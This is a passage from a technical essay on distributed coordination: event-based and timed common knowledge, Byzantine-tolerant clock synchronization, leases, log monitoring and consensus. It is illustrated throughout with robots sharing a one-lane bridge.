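The bridge rule fits the same notation. A crossing takes 10 seconds, so for W to enter only after E has left, it must enter at least 10 seconds after E does, which is written δ(W, E) = −10. If W may wait indefinitely, δ(E, W) is infinite. Even then, the definition requires W to cross eventually once E has crossed, so E's message must be certain to arrive eventually. The bridge rule is weaker because it never requires W to cross.

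A deadline makes the task harder. Suppose W must enter no more than 15 seconds after E, and messages take between 0 and 5 seconds. E can send a message as it enters, and W can wait 10 seconds after receiving it. W then enters between 10 and 15 seconds after E, as the rule requires.

This method fails with a deadline of 12 seconds. When the message arrives, E may have only just entered, so W must wait at least 10 more seconds. But E may have entered 5 seconds earlier, leaving W only 7 seconds. A more predictable network would solve the problem. So would including the sending time in the message, if W had a good enough clock to compare it with. If there were no limit on the delay, no deadline would be long enough. Gonczarowski proves that agents cannot meet mutual time limits unless the delay is bounded.

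### Tying knowledge to events

A designer can use the weaker forms of common knowledge to work out what a group can do with imperfect timing, but they do not explain how people can seal a deal with a handshake that, strictly speaking, never becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, argue that the problem comes from asking what everyone knows at one instant. They instead ask what each person knows when a particular event happens to them.

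They illustrate this with two generals who want to attack a city together at sundown if conditions are good. Each must start preparing at least an hour beforehand, but wants to avoid preparing for an attack that never happens. Around noon, general A learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary to general B. The emissary is certain to arrive, but the trip takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, though both can recognise noon and sundown.

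Common knowledge in the usual sense does not arise before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But consider what each general knows at the relevant event:

- As A sends the emissary, she knows that conditions will be good and that B will hear this by about two o'clock.
- As B receives the emissary, he knows that A sent the news and what she knew as she sent it.
- As A sends the emissary, she also knows that B will know all this when he receives it, and so on without end.

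A can therefore start preparing when she sends the emissary, and B when he receives the news. If the sun sets at six, both have hours to spare. Further layers of knowledge take no extra time, because they all refer to the same two events.

The general definition is again a fixed point, and it uses one event for each agent, which that agent notices when it happens. A fact φ is common knowledge between the agents at those events if all the events occur at some time in the run and each agent, whenever its event occurs, knows both φ and that this whole condition holds. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending a message creates such common knowledge of its content, between the sender when she sends it and the receiver when he receives it, if and only if, in every run, either both events occur or neither does. The two events may be far apart in time, so a carrier pigeon that takes seven or eight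 hours is enough, as long as it always arrives.

This definition keeps some of the most useful consequences of common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses study a family of attack games in which a failed attack carries an infinite penalty. They prove that the players do best by attacking as soon as they have event-based common knowledge that conditions are good and that both will learn this in time. In one of these games, A must attack by period 49 and B by period 99, but A's message takes 50 or 51 periods to arrive. A therefore has to attack before B has heard anything, and can do so safely because she knows what B will know when the message arrives.

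The definition does not make simultaneous action possible. The generals can attack together only because both can see the sun set. They still could not begin preparing at the same instant, because the length of the emissary's trip is uncertain. The definition also does not help if the enemy might capture the emissary, because A could then send the news without B ever receiving it.

Conditional rules face a further limit, because the fact a rule depends on may change between the two events. Gonczarowski and Moses give the example of a message about rain that is sent on a wet Monday and arrives on a sunny Tuesday. Similarly, E and W can have event-based common knowledge that the river was below the mark at noon, but W cannot infer from this whether it is below the mark when W reaches the bridge.

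### How much common knowledge do groups need?

*Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) argues that agents can act jointly without common belief about what each of them will do, which many philosophers and AI researchers have held to be necessary. In its counterexample, General Y finds an enemy camp that is too strong for her troops, and she has to move on. She sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell General Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, Y hears a false report that the enemy has captured Z. At noon Z arrives, learns of the enemy and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping. Y had given up on the plan before Z heard of it, so they never both believed in it at the same time.

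Friedenberg and Halpern say that Y and Z had action-stamped common belief. This means that whenever an agent acts as part of the plan, it believes that the others do their part, that they believe the same when they act, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that if every agent believes something whenever it acts, in every possible run, all the further layers of belief about each other's beliefs follow.

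The choice of definition can affect what a machine does. In another example, rescuers enter a collapsed building and adjust the structure so that a robot can lift off the roof. The adjustment makes it more dangerous for them to leave. They expect the robot within three hours, but it takes eight. If the robot requires common belief, it will refuse to start, because the rescuers might have stopped expecting it by then, and everyone will wait a week for heavier machinery. It can start at once if it considers only what the rescuers believed while they were working.

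But joint compliance requires more than belief. Y's mistake did no harm because she had already set the traps. If the soldier had told Z about traps that did not exist, Z would have attacked with all the right beliefs and the enemy would have escaped.

Common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989, is another alternative, and it replaces certainty with probability. Each agent believes the fact with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that the others do, and so on. Suppose A and B each gain 1 point if they act together in good conditions, lose 2 if they act alone or in bad conditions, and get nothing if they stay at home. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and only A can see which they are. If conditions are good, A acts after sending B one message, which has a 1% chance of being lost. B acts if the message arrives. When the message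 arrives, good conditions are common 0.99-belief. A gains 0.97 points on average by acting, and B has no reason to do anything else.

Now let their devices confirm every message automatically, confirm every confirmation, and continue until one goes missing. This is a version of Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989, and the extra information ruins the plan:

1. If B receives nothing, conditions are almost certainly bad, so B stays at home.
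2. If A's first message brings no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation went missing. The message is slightly more likely to be the one, because there is a confirmation to lose only if the message arrived. A therefore thinks it more likely than not that B is at home, and A stays at home too.
3. If B's confirmation brings no reply, B reasons about A in the same way. The argument continues through any number of confirmations.

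At every stage, an agent assigns a probability of just over one half to the other being one step further back. So good conditions never become common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many confirmations the agents exchange. Gonczarowski and Moses note that action-stamped common belief holds in the electronic mail game, whereas their event-based common knowledge does not. They count this in favour of their definition, since the agents in the game cannot coordinate as they could with common knowledge.

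Some critics argue that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, because it requires complete certainty at every layer and a real agent can always doubt a clock, a message or another agent's attention. Yet people meet for dinner, and would still do so even if their phones sent a confirmation of every confirmation. These critics think that common p-belief and experience of how others behave explain most real coordination, and that the electronic mail game mainly exposes a fault in the theory of rationality behind it. That theory assumes that each player expects the other to follow the whole chain of reasoning, though few people would follow it.

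One reply is that a solution to the coordinated attack problem must guarantee coordination, so a plan that works 99% of the time does not solve it. If the rule exists to prevent collisions, even a 1% failure rate may be too high. The critics' doubts also apply to the event-based definition, because the generals at sundown depend on an emissary who is certain to arrive.

Halpern and Moses take a middle position. They consider it safe in many cases for agents to act as if they had common knowledge, as long as nothing the agents ever observe could contradict this assumption. But this condition covers only what the agents can observe, so two robots that can't detect cracks could meet it, let go of the sheet of glass a moment apart and never learn that it had broken.

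How much common knowledge matters in practice therefore depends on the rule and on how much risk it allows. If it allows none, the requirements are as follows:

| When the agents must act | Knowledge they need | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| At the same instant | Common knowledge | An exactly known message delay, or identical clocks and a known maximum delay |
| Within ε of one another | Epsilon-common knowledge | Broadcasts that reach everyone within ε, or clocks within ε of one another and a known maximum delay |
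| With a minimum and maximum gap for each pair | Timely common knowledge | Message delays predictable enough for the gaps |
| In a fixed order | Nested knowledge, with one more layer for each agent in the sequence | A chain of messages with any delay |
| Eventually, if any of them acts | Eventual common knowledge | A network that delivers every message in the end |

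## Keeping clocks close enough for rules about time

The bridge timetable works only if the robots' clocks stay within a known distance of one another, and so does any order to act at a stated clock time. The 2-second limit on skew, the difference between two clocks' readings, has been an assumption so far. Two quantities decide whether the robots can meet it:

- Drift is the rate at which a clock gains or loses time. Daliot, Dolev and Parnas, in *Linear-time Self-stabilizing Byzantine Clock Synchronization*, give one part in a million as typical. If one clock gains at this rate and another loses at it, they take between 11 and 12 days to move 2 seconds apart.
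- Delay uncertainty, written u, is the gap between the longest and the shortest time a message can take. If every message takes between 90 and 100 milliseconds, u is 10 milliseconds.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington use "consistency" to mean that clocks agree with one another and "accuracy" to mean that they match real time. Accurate clocks are also consistent, because if each is within 1 second of real time, no two differ by more than 2 seconds. Consistency is enough for the bridge, but a rule against deliveries after ten at night requires accuracy.

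### The smallest skew that messages can guarantee

Suppose agents A and B have clocks that run at exactly the right speed but start with arbitrary readings. Neither agent ever fails, and every message takes between 90 and 100 milliseconds. A and B exchange as many messages as they like and then correct their clocks. They still cannot guarantee a skew below 5 milliseconds, which is u/2. The proof compares two possible histories:

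1. In one history, every message from A to B takes 90 milliseconds and every message from B to A takes 100. After the corrections, A's clock is ahead of B's by some amount x, which may be negative.
2. In the other, A does everything 10 milliseconds earlier, and A's clock reads 10 milliseconds more at every moment. A therefore acts at the same clock readings as before. Its messages leave earlier but arrive when they did before, so they take 100 milliseconds. Messages to A arrive earlier, so they take 90.

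The network allows all these delays. In both histories each agent receives the same messages at the same readings of its own clock, so each makes the same correction. But in the second history A's clock is ahead by x + 10 milliseconds. If the agents guarantee a skew of at most s, both x and x + 10 must lie between −s and s, so s is at least 5 milliseconds.

*Synchronizing Clocks in a Distributed System* (Lundelius, 1984) proves that n agents cannot guarantee a clock skew below u(1 − 1/n), where u is the uncertainty in message delay. If u is 10 milliseconds, the limit is 5 milliseconds for two agents and 7.5 for four, and it approaches 10 as the group grows.

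The proof numbers the agents from 1 to n. It starts with a history in which messages to higher-numbered agents take the shortest possible time and messages to lower-numbered agents take the longest. It then shifts agent 1 earlier by u, then agent 2 as well, and so on up to agent n − 1. Each shift produces another permitted history that looks the same to every agent. Let vᵢ be agent i's corrected reading at some late moment in the original history, and let γ be the skew that the agents guarantee. Then:

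> vₙ ≤ v₁ + γ, in the original history
>
> vᵢ + u ≤ vᵢ₊₁ + γ, after the shift of agent i, for each i from 1 to n − 1

Adding up these n inequalities cancels all the readings and leaves (n − 1)u ≤ nγ, which is the bound.

A simple method attains it. Each agent sends its clock reading to all the others. The receiver adds the midpoint of the delay range, here 95 milliseconds, to estimate the sender's current reading. It then averages its estimated differences from all the agents, counting zero for itself, and corrects its clock by that average. Any two agents each misjudge the other's clock by at most u/2, and their estimates of each of the other n − 2 clocks differ by at most u. These errors total at most (n − 1)u, and averaging divides them by n, so the corrected clocks differ by at most u(1 − 1/n).

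Real clocks do worse because they also drift. Khanchandani and Lenzen (2016) point out in *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Clock Synchronization with Optimal Precision* that the skew can reach at least the drift between two clocks multiplied by the time between exchanges. With good clocks, this adds little. If two clocks differ in speed by two parts in a million and the agents compare them once a minute, drift adds 0.12 milliseconds.

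Uncertainty about message delay is the larger problem for the robots at the bridge. Their messages take from 0 to 5 seconds, so two robots using only these messages could not guarantee a skew below 2.5 seconds. They need a more predictable link or an outside time source to stay within 2 seconds.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.852* (2009), a set of lecture slides on distributed algorithms, practical systems use outside time sources, such as GPS or the internet's time service NTP, and typically ignore the possibility that these fail. *Node-Initiated Byzantine Consensus Without a Common Clock* (Dolev and Lenzen, 2013) describes a hypothetical attack on a bank that copies its data to several centres. The bank keeps the copies identical with a fault-tolerant protocol that starts once a second by the clock. The attacker doesn't tamper with the centres themselves, but sends them conflicting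 times from outside. Most operations stop, and in a few cases the centres commit inconsistent data.

### A clock that shows two different times

The attacker's time source is Byzantine, and so is a clock that shows different values to different agents, which Lamport and Melliar-Smith call a two-faced clock in *Synchronizing Clocks in the Presence of Faults* (1985). Suppose three agents try to synchronize their clocks by each adopting the middle of the three readings. A's clock reads 0 seconds and B's reads 4. C sends −4 to A and 8 to B, so A sees −4, 0 and 4, and B sees 0, 4 and 8. Both A and B already have the middle reading, so neither adjusts its clock. As they drift further apart, C can change its false readings to keep them from correcting.

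Dolev, Halpern and Strong (1984), in *On the Possibility and Impossibility of Achieving Clock Synchronization*, proved that no procedure can keep clocks synchronized among three agents when one is faulty, unless they have some further protection, such as digital signatures. In a setting where each agent has an internal timer and the speeds of honest timers can differ by up to 1%, the procedure must keep honest clocks within a fixed margin of one another and roughly in step with their own timers. The proof shows how a faulty agent can make an honest agent's clock run arbitrarily fast.

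1. Agents 1 and 2 are honest, and agent 1's timer runs 1% faster than agent 2's. Agent 3 is faulty and sends agent 1 nothing. Agent 1's clock has to keep pace with its timer, and agent 2's clock has to stay near agent 1's, so agent 2 speeds up by 1%.
2. Now agent 1 is faulty and sends agent 2 the messages it would have sent in step 1. Agent 2 cannot tell the difference and speeds up again. So any faulty agent can speed up any honest one by 1%.
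3. Next, agent 1 is honest and has the faster timer, while a faulty agent 3 speeds it up as in step 2. Agent 1's clock gains 1% on a timer that is itself 1% fast. Agent 2 has to follow, and gains about 2%.
4. A faulty agent 1 can imitate step 3 too, and so on. After 70 such steps agent 2's clock runs at about double speed, and further steps take it past any limit the designer might set.

The same argument applies to any group of n agents with f faulty members if n is at most 3f, because the group can be split into three sets of at most f members, each behaving like one of the three agents. Tolerating f faulty members therefore requires n to be at least 3f + 1, which means four clocks to tolerate one fault and seven to tolerate two.

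The requirement that clocks keep pace with their timers is needed because, as Dolev and colleagues show, agents could otherwise keep their clocks close together without sending any messages, by using the logarithm of their timers as the time. If two timers' speeds differ by a constant factor, their logarithms differ by a constant amount. But such a clock keeps slowing down, so each one-minute slot at the bridge would last longer than the one before.

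The proof fails at step 4 if agents sign their messages. To imitate an agent that agent 3 has misled, agent 1 may have to show agent 2 messages that agent 3 never sent, and it cannot forge agent 3's signature. Lamport and Melliar-Smith give an algorithm using signatures that works if fewer than half the agents are faulty, so three clocks can tolerate one fault. A signature proves who sent a reading but not that the reading is right. But if a faulty clock signs two different readings for the same moment, the agents that received them can expose it by comparing them.

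Clock skew has a lower limit even when agents sign their messages. *Optimal Clock Synchronization with Signatures* (2022) proves that when between a third and half of the agents may be faulty, the smallest achievable skew is proportional to the delay uncertainty plus the drift that builds up while a message is in transit. This holds even if the honest clocks start in perfect agreement and messages between honest agents take a known time, because the delay of messages to and from faulty agents can still vary.

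### Averages and midpoints

A group with enough honest members can keep its clocks close together without signatures by repeatedly averaging them, as long as a wildly wrong reading cannot shift the average much. In one of Lamport and Melliar-Smith's algorithms, each agent reads all the clocks, leaves out any reading too far from its own, and sets its clock to the average of the rest.

In an example with no drift or errors in reading, three honest clocks read 0, 4 and 8 milliseconds, and a fourth can send false readings. Each agent averages its own reading with any others up to 8 milliseconds away. A false reading does the most damage at the limit of what an agent will accept, so the fourth clock does the most harm by sending −8 to the agent at 0 and 16 to the agent at 8. Those agents then compute averages of 1 and 7, and the spread falls only from 8 milliseconds to 6.

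Their other two algorithms use the median. The agents first run an agreement protocol on every clock reading, so that all honest agents have the same list and compute the same median. Lundelius notes that the number of messages required grows exponentially with the number of faults.

The midpoint algorithm in Lundelius's thesis needs no such agreement. It usually goes by the name Welch–Lynch, because Lundelius later published as Welch. Each agent sorts the readings, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and moves to the midpoint between the lowest and highest that remain. Suppose the fourth clock sends −100 to two of the agents and +100 to the third:

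| Agent's own clock (ms) | Readings it has | After discarding one at each end | New clock (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100, 0, 4, 8 | 0, 4 | 2 |
| 4 | −100, 0, 4, 8 | 0, 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 0, 4, 8, 100 | 4, 8 | 6 |

The spread of the honest clocks has halved, from 8 milliseconds to 4, and no other false readings would have left them further apart. Whatever the fourth clock sends, each agent's lowest remaining reading is between 0 and 4 and its highest is between 4 and 8, so every midpoint is between 2 and 6. The same argument works in general, because with at least 3f + 1 clocks, discarding the f lowest and f highest readings always leaves a range that lies within the honest clocks' range and contains their median.

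If each reading may be wrong by up to δ, a round turns a spread of x into at most x/2 + 2δ, so the spread settles at about 4δ. With exact readings, it would keep halving. An agent that assumes each message took the middle delay misreads a clock by at most u/2, so the final skew is about 2u. When u is 10 milliseconds, the skew is about 20 milliseconds, while the lower bound for four fault-free clocks is 7.5 milliseconds. The example above would therefore need a link with more predictable delays.

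TTP and FlexRay, two communication systems for cars and aircraft, derive from this algorithm. FlexRay also adjusts the clocks' speeds, but within fixed limits. Khanchandani and Lenzen show that in the worst case most clocks can run so fast that another clock reaches its adjustment limit before catching up, which makes the speed correction useless. Their version slowly pulls every clock back to its normal speed.

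### Recovering after all the clocks fail

The midpoint algorithm keeps clocks close together if they start that way and fewer than a third are ever faulty at once. A burst of radiation or a brief network failure can violate both conditions and leave every clock with an arbitrary reading. A self-stabilising algorithm brings the honest agents' clocks back together from any state, once enough agents and the network work properly again.

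Agents that cannot trust any clock reading can still coordinate by sending pulses, which carry no time at all. *Max Planck Institute for Informatics' Fault-Tolerant Clock Synchronization*, a set of lecture notes, gives a simple method, which is not itself self-stabilising. With four agents and at most one fault, it works as follows:

1. An agent sends "propose" to all the others when its own timer runs out, or when it has received proposals from at least two agents. One of those two must be honest, so a faulty agent cannot start a round alone.
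2. An agent pulses when it has proposals from at least three agents.

When one agent pulses, at least two of its three proposals came from honest agents, which sent them to everyone. If a message takes at most d, every honest agent will have those two proposals within d and will propose as well. Within another d, every honest agent will have three proposals and pulse, so their pulses are at most 2d apart.

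Lenzen and Rybicki (2017) achieve the same 2d with a self-stabilising algorithm in *Self-stabilising Byzantine Clock Synchronisation is Almost as Easy as Consensus*. Daliot and colleagues turn pulses into full clocks by having the agents agree, after each pulse, on what time the next pulse will mark. The agreed time may still be wrong. If all the clocks have lost the time of day, the agents cannot recover it by exchanging messages and need an outside source.

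The cost of recovery is precision, because d is usually much larger than u. The following figures assume that messages take between 90 and 100 milliseconds and ignore drift:

| Algorithm | Recovers from any state | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint algorithm | No | about 2u, or 20 ms |
| Lenzen and Rybicki | Yes | 2d, or 200 ms |
| Daliot and colleagues, basic version | Yes | 11d, or 1,100 ms |
| Daliot and colleagues, refined version | Yes | 3d, or 300 ms |
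| Khanchandani and Lenzen | Yes | 2u to 4u, or 20 to 40 ms |

Khanchandani and Lenzen avoid the loss of precision by combining two algorithms. A coarse self-stabilising algorithm restarts the midpoint algorithm after a failure, and the midpoint algorithm controls the clocks in normal operation. Any of these algorithms would keep the robots within their 2-second limit if they had a link this fast, but none can if messages take anywhere from 0 to 5 seconds.

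### The guard interval at the bridge

Once a designer has a limit on skew, the timetable can allow for it. Suppose E may enter no later than g seconds before the change of direction, by E's clock, and W may enter from the moment of the change, by W's clock. W's clock is at most 2 seconds ahead of E's, so if E enters at the last permitted moment, W may enter as soon as g − 2 seconds later. E needs 10 seconds to cross, so the guard interval g must be at least 12 seconds. Drift during the crossing adds only about 20 microseconds.

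The last permitted entry moves from second 50 to second 48, which rules out the crash between E and W. The cost in usable time depends on the length of the slots:

| Length of each slot | Time open for entry | Share of the slot | Longest wait for a robot that just misses its slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 8 seconds | 40% | 32 seconds |
| 1 minute | 48 seconds | 80% | 72 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 288 seconds | 96% | 312 seconds |

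With one-minute slots, perfect clocks would raise the usable share only to 83%, because the crossing takes up most of the guard interval. Longer slots or faster robots would increase traffic more than better clocks would.

Leaving 12 seconds prevents a collision, but it does not guarantee that both robots comply with the timetable as written. If W's clock is 2 seconds ahead of real time, W enters the empty bridge at 12:00:58, which is still an eastbound minute. To prevent this, the designer needs a limit on how far each clock can be from real time. If that limit is *a* seconds, robots must wait *a* seconds after their slot opens and make their last entry 10 + *a* seconds before it closes. These margins total 10 + 2*a* seconds, which is 12 if every clock is within 1 second of real time and 14 if a clock may be wrong by 2.

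The calculation protects only robots whose clocks are within the limit. A robot that has lost contact with the others can work out how long its clock will stay within that limit. If the last exchange left all clocks within 1 second of one another and each drifts by at most one part in a million, the robot has nearly six days before the skew can reach 2 seconds. After that, it has to stay off the bridge.

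A guard interval that is long enough for a small network may be too short for a larger one. Fan and Lynch (2004), in *Gradient Clock Synchronization*, proved that the worst-case skew between neighbours depends on the size of the whole network as well as on the distance between them. The skew grows very slowly, at least in proportion to log D / log log D, where D is the network's diameter, but this growth means that no fixed guard interval is safe for networks of every size.

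Sparse networks are also more vulnerable to faulty clocks. According to Bund, Lenzen and Rosenbaum (2019), in *Fault Tolerant Gradient Clock Synchronization*, an agent with only two neighbours, one of them Byzantine, cannot reliably decide which to follow. To tolerate f faults, they propose replacing each agent with a cluster of 3f + 1 connected copies. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that a cluster of four has more than one faulty member is about 0.06%. A shared power supply or software error would make the failures less independent and reduce the benefit.

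### Leases

A lease assigns the bridge on request, rather than in advance as a timetable does. A central computer, the grantor, gives one robot the right to use the bridge for a limited time and gives that right to no other robot until the time is over.

If the lease ends at a stated clock time, such as 12:01:00, skew matters in the same way as at a change of direction. With clocks up to 2 seconds apart, the holder can be off the bridge by 12:00:59 on its own clock, and the grantor can wait until 12:01:01 on its own clock before granting the next lease. Other margins also work if they add up to at least 2 seconds.

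A lease can also state a length of time, and then the clocks do not have to agree on the time of day. They only need a limit on drift. In its treatment of timeouts, MIT OpenCourseWare explains that an agent that must be sure a certain time has passed has to count as if its own clock were fast. The holder of a lease needs the opposite precaution, and must count as if its clock were slow. For a 60-second lease and clocks that may be fast or slow by 1%:

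- The holder starts counting when it sends its request, and is off the bridge by the time its clock has counted 59.4 seconds. Even if the clock is slow, no more than 60 seconds have passed.
- The grantor starts counting when it grants the lease, which is always after the request. It waits until its clock has counted 60.6 seconds. Even if the clock is fast, at least 60 seconds have passed.

The holder therefore always leaves before the next lease begins. If the holder's clock is fast and the grantor's is slow, the bridge stands empty for 2.4 seconds between leases. Slow messages waste more time. If the request and the reply each take 5 seconds, the holder loses 10 seconds of its lease before it can enter. Starting the count when the reply arrives would save this time, but the lease might already have ended by then if the network has no limit on delay.

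Leases also avoid the problem of the late closure order. On an asynchronous network, W could never rule out that an order was on its way. If W may enter only with a current lease, the operator can close the bridge by granting no more leases. The closure takes effect just over a minute later, even if no message reaches any robot. However, the operator can no longer close the bridge at once, and W has to wait whenever the network is too slow to deliver a lease in time. An expired lease also does not remove a robot that has broken down halfway across, so the grantor needs another way to check that the bridge is empty.

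### Checking the logs afterwards

Skew also limits what anyone can establish later. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether E had left the bridge before W entered. E's log gives the time of its exit by E's clock, and W's log gives the time of its entry by W's. Each real time could lie anywhere in a range around its timestamp, and when the ranges overlap, the inspector cannot put the events in order. With a skew of up to 2 seconds, there are three possible verdicts:

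| W's entry time minus E's exit time | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds or more | E had left, so the robots complied |
| Between −2 and 2 seconds | Undetermined |
| Less than −2 seconds | Both were on the bridge, so they broke the rule |

Without the guard interval, E could log its exit and W its entry at 12:01:00, and the logs would not show whether both had been on the bridge at once. With it, E logs its exit by 12:00:58 and W logs its entry at 12:01:00 or later. The 2 seconds that prevent the collision are also just enough to prove that the robots complied. W's log can also prove that E left first, without any clocks, if it shows that W received the message "I have left" from E before entering.

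For longer logs, a program called a monitor can do this reasoning. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) uses a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints describe the timestamps, the messages and the largest possible skew, and the solver looks for an order of events that satisfies them and breaks the rule. If it finds one, the agents may have broken the rule. This isn't proof, since the events may have happened in another order, but in that case the agents may have complied only by luck.

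Similar methods can check deadlines. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022) applies such a method to transactions that span several blockchains, which have no common clock. Earlier work on blockchain monitoring mostly assumed a common clock.

Exact monitoring takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible orders to check. If two robots each log five events so close together that the timestamps do not settle the order between the robots' events, there are 252 ways to interleave them. With ten events each there are 184,756, and with three robots and five events each there are 756,756.

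*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor that reduces this work for rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a language for statements about how measured quantities change over time, such as "whenever the river is above 40 centimetres, the bridge is empty within 10 seconds". The monitor replaces the separate interleavings with a simpler description that covers all of them, and possibly some behaviour that could not have occurred. If the rule holds throughout this wider set, the agents followed it, and if it fails throughout, they broke it. Otherwise the monitor cannot decide, even in some cases where an exact monitor could.

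Bonakdarpour and colleagues report that this gives a significant speedup but loses precision. They recover the precision by combining the approximate monitor with an exact one, which is needed only where the approximate monitor has not reached a definite verdict. Even the exact monitor cannot decide some cases, because the logs are compatible with both compliance and violation. More computing time cannot resolve these cases, but more closely synchronized clocks or more messages between the robots could have prevented them.

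## Agreeing on the facts a rule depends on

Robots with well-synchronised clocks can still break a rule if they disagree about the river's level. In the flood example, the river is at 41 centimetres, above the 40-centimetre mark, so the bridge is closed. W's sensor reads 42, but E's reads 39, so E drives onto the bridge. E might have stayed off if the robots had first compared readings and voted.

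Suppose two more robots, X and Y, also have sensors. X reads 40.5. Y is Byzantine, so it may send different readings to different robots. Every robot sends its reading to the others and takes the median of the four readings, which is the midpoint of the middle two. Y sends 38 to E, and 43 to W and X.

| Robot | Readings it has | Median | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 38, 39, 40.5, 42 | 39.75 | Open |
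| W | 39, 40.5, 42, 43 | 41.25 | Closed |
| X | 39, 40.5, 42, 43 | 41.25 | Closed |

E still drives onto the bridge, because the robots applied the same rule to different lists.

A consensus protocol is meant to prevent this. University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a set of lecture slides, gives general versions of the three demands that the two generals faced:

- **Agreement:** all correct agents decide on the same value.
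- **Validity:** a correct agent proposed that value.
- **Termination:** every correct agent decides in finite time.

Each demand rules out a simple solution. Robots that always treat the bridge as closed will agree and finish, but they ignore their sensors. Robots that each follow their own sensor will finish with legitimate values, but they may not agree. Robots that wait forever never make a wrong decision, but they also never finish.

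### Four robots, one of them faulty

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), solve the problem by having agents cross-check every value. Their oral-messages algorithm assumes that the network delivers every message correctly, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect when a message is missing. With four robots and at most one Byzantine fault, the robots repeat these steps for each reading:

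1. The robot that took the reading sends it to the other three.
2. Each of those three tells the other two what it received.
3. Each of the three now has one direct and two relayed versions of the reading, and uses the middle one.

When W sends its reading of 42, E receives 42 directly from W and again from X. Even if Y relays a false number, the middle of the three is still 42. When Y sends 38 to E and 43 to W and X, both W and X tell E that Y's reading is 43, so E also uses 43. If Y sends a different number to each robot, W, X and E still end up with the same three numbers and pick the same middle one.

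E, W and X therefore all have the list 39, 40.5, 42, 43. They all compute a median of 41.25 and stay off the bridge. The exchange takes nine messages per reading. With seven robots and up to two faults, it takes 156 messages per reading if the robots send every relayed value separately.

Three robots are too few to tolerate one fault. Suppose W reports "closed" to E and Y, and Y falsely tells E that W reported "open". W is honest, so validity requires E to use "closed". E would receive the same messages if W were faulty and told E "closed" and Y "open", so E must use "closed" in that case too. By the same reasoning, Y must then use "open", and the two honest robots, E and Y, disagree.

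Lamport and colleagues give this argument but warn that equally plausible arguments have led to false results, and they refer readers to a rigorous proof. As with clocks, the result extends to larger groups, so a group without signatures needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f Byzantine faults.

Signatures expose conflicting reports, as they expose conflicting clock readings. E and Y can then apply a fixed rule to W's two reports, such as treating the bridge as closed if W reported it closed in either one. With signatures, a synchronous group can agree despite any number of faults. But if most of the sensors are faulty, the robots may agree on a bad reading.

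### Why agreement takes several rounds

The four robots needed two rounds of messages to tolerate one fault. According to the blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), any protocol that tolerates t crashes on a synchronous network has a possible run that takes t + 1 rounds, as long as at least two agents keep working. Random choices can reduce the average to a constant number of rounds, but long runs remain possible.

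Signatures do not remove this limit either. Aspnes explains that a faulty agent can hold back a signed value until the last round, then send it to only some of the others. If the protocol has one round, Y can send its reading to W alone. A second round lets W pass it on. But if X is also faulty, Y can send the reading only to X in round one, and X can send it only to W in round two, leaving W no time to share it. With f + 1 rounds, a reading that first reaches W in the last round carries f + 1 signatures. At least one of those signatures belongs to an honest robot, which has already sent the reading to everyone.

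Each round must last long enough for every message to arrive. Lamport and colleagues calculate this as the longest message delay plus the largest clock skew. At the bridge, this is 5 + 2 = 7 seconds, so the robots need 14 seconds to tolerate one fault and 21 to tolerate two. If the river is rising by 3 centimetres a minute, it rises 0.7 centimetres during those 14 seconds, so the level the robots agree on may already be out of date.

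### When messages have no time limit

On an asynchronous network, an agent that has crashed looks the same as one whose messages are slow. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol (one without random choices) can guarantee consensus on such a network if even one agent may crash. This holds even if the network delivers every message exactly once and no agent sends anything false.

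Their proof takes any protocol that never produces two different decisions and constructs a run in which it never produces one:

1. **Some starting votes leave the result open.** Suppose every set of votes settled the result in advance. Change one robot's vote at a time, moving from a set that leads to "open" to one that leads to "closed". At some step, a single robot's vote changes the result. But if that robot crashes before sending anything, the others cannot tell the two sets apart and must decide the same way in both.
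2. **The next message need not settle it.** Suppose the result is still open and a message is waiting. If delivering that message always settled the result, there would be a point at which the result depended on whether the message arrived just before or just after some other event. If the two events happen to different robots, their order makes no difference. If they happen to the same robot, it might then crash, and the others would have to decide without knowing the order.
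3. **This can continue forever.** The network can deliver each waiting message at a moment that leaves the result open.

No robot crashes in this endless run. The protocol fails because it has to allow for a crash that might have happened.

Fischer and colleagues leave open the possibility of consensus in practice, and suggest assuming more about timing or requiring only that the protocol finish with probability 1. They also show that the agents can always decide if a majority are working at the start and none crashes later, even without knowing which agents were dead at the start.

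Engineers can choose from several standard protocols. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists Paxos and Raft, which tolerate f crashes with 2f + 1 machines, and PBFT, which tolerates f Byzantine faults with 3f + 1. All three preserve agreement even when the network is slow, but they may stall until it recovers. Robots waiting to enter the bridge can safely wait for a stalled vote, but robots already on it can't if the vote is to decide whether they must leave.

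### Close readings and a sharp threshold

The river level is a number, so the robots could try to agree on it only roughly. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985) study this weaker goal in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. The correct agents must finish with values within a chosen distance ε of one another, and each value must lie within the range of the correct agents' starting values. Deterministic agents can guarantee this even on an asynchronous network, where they can't guarantee exact consensus.

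The midpoint algorithm for clocks is one method of this kind. If the four robots apply it to their river readings on a synchronous network, each round at least halves the spread of the honest readings. The readings from E, W and X start 3 centimetres apart and are within 0.1 centimetres of each other after five rounds.

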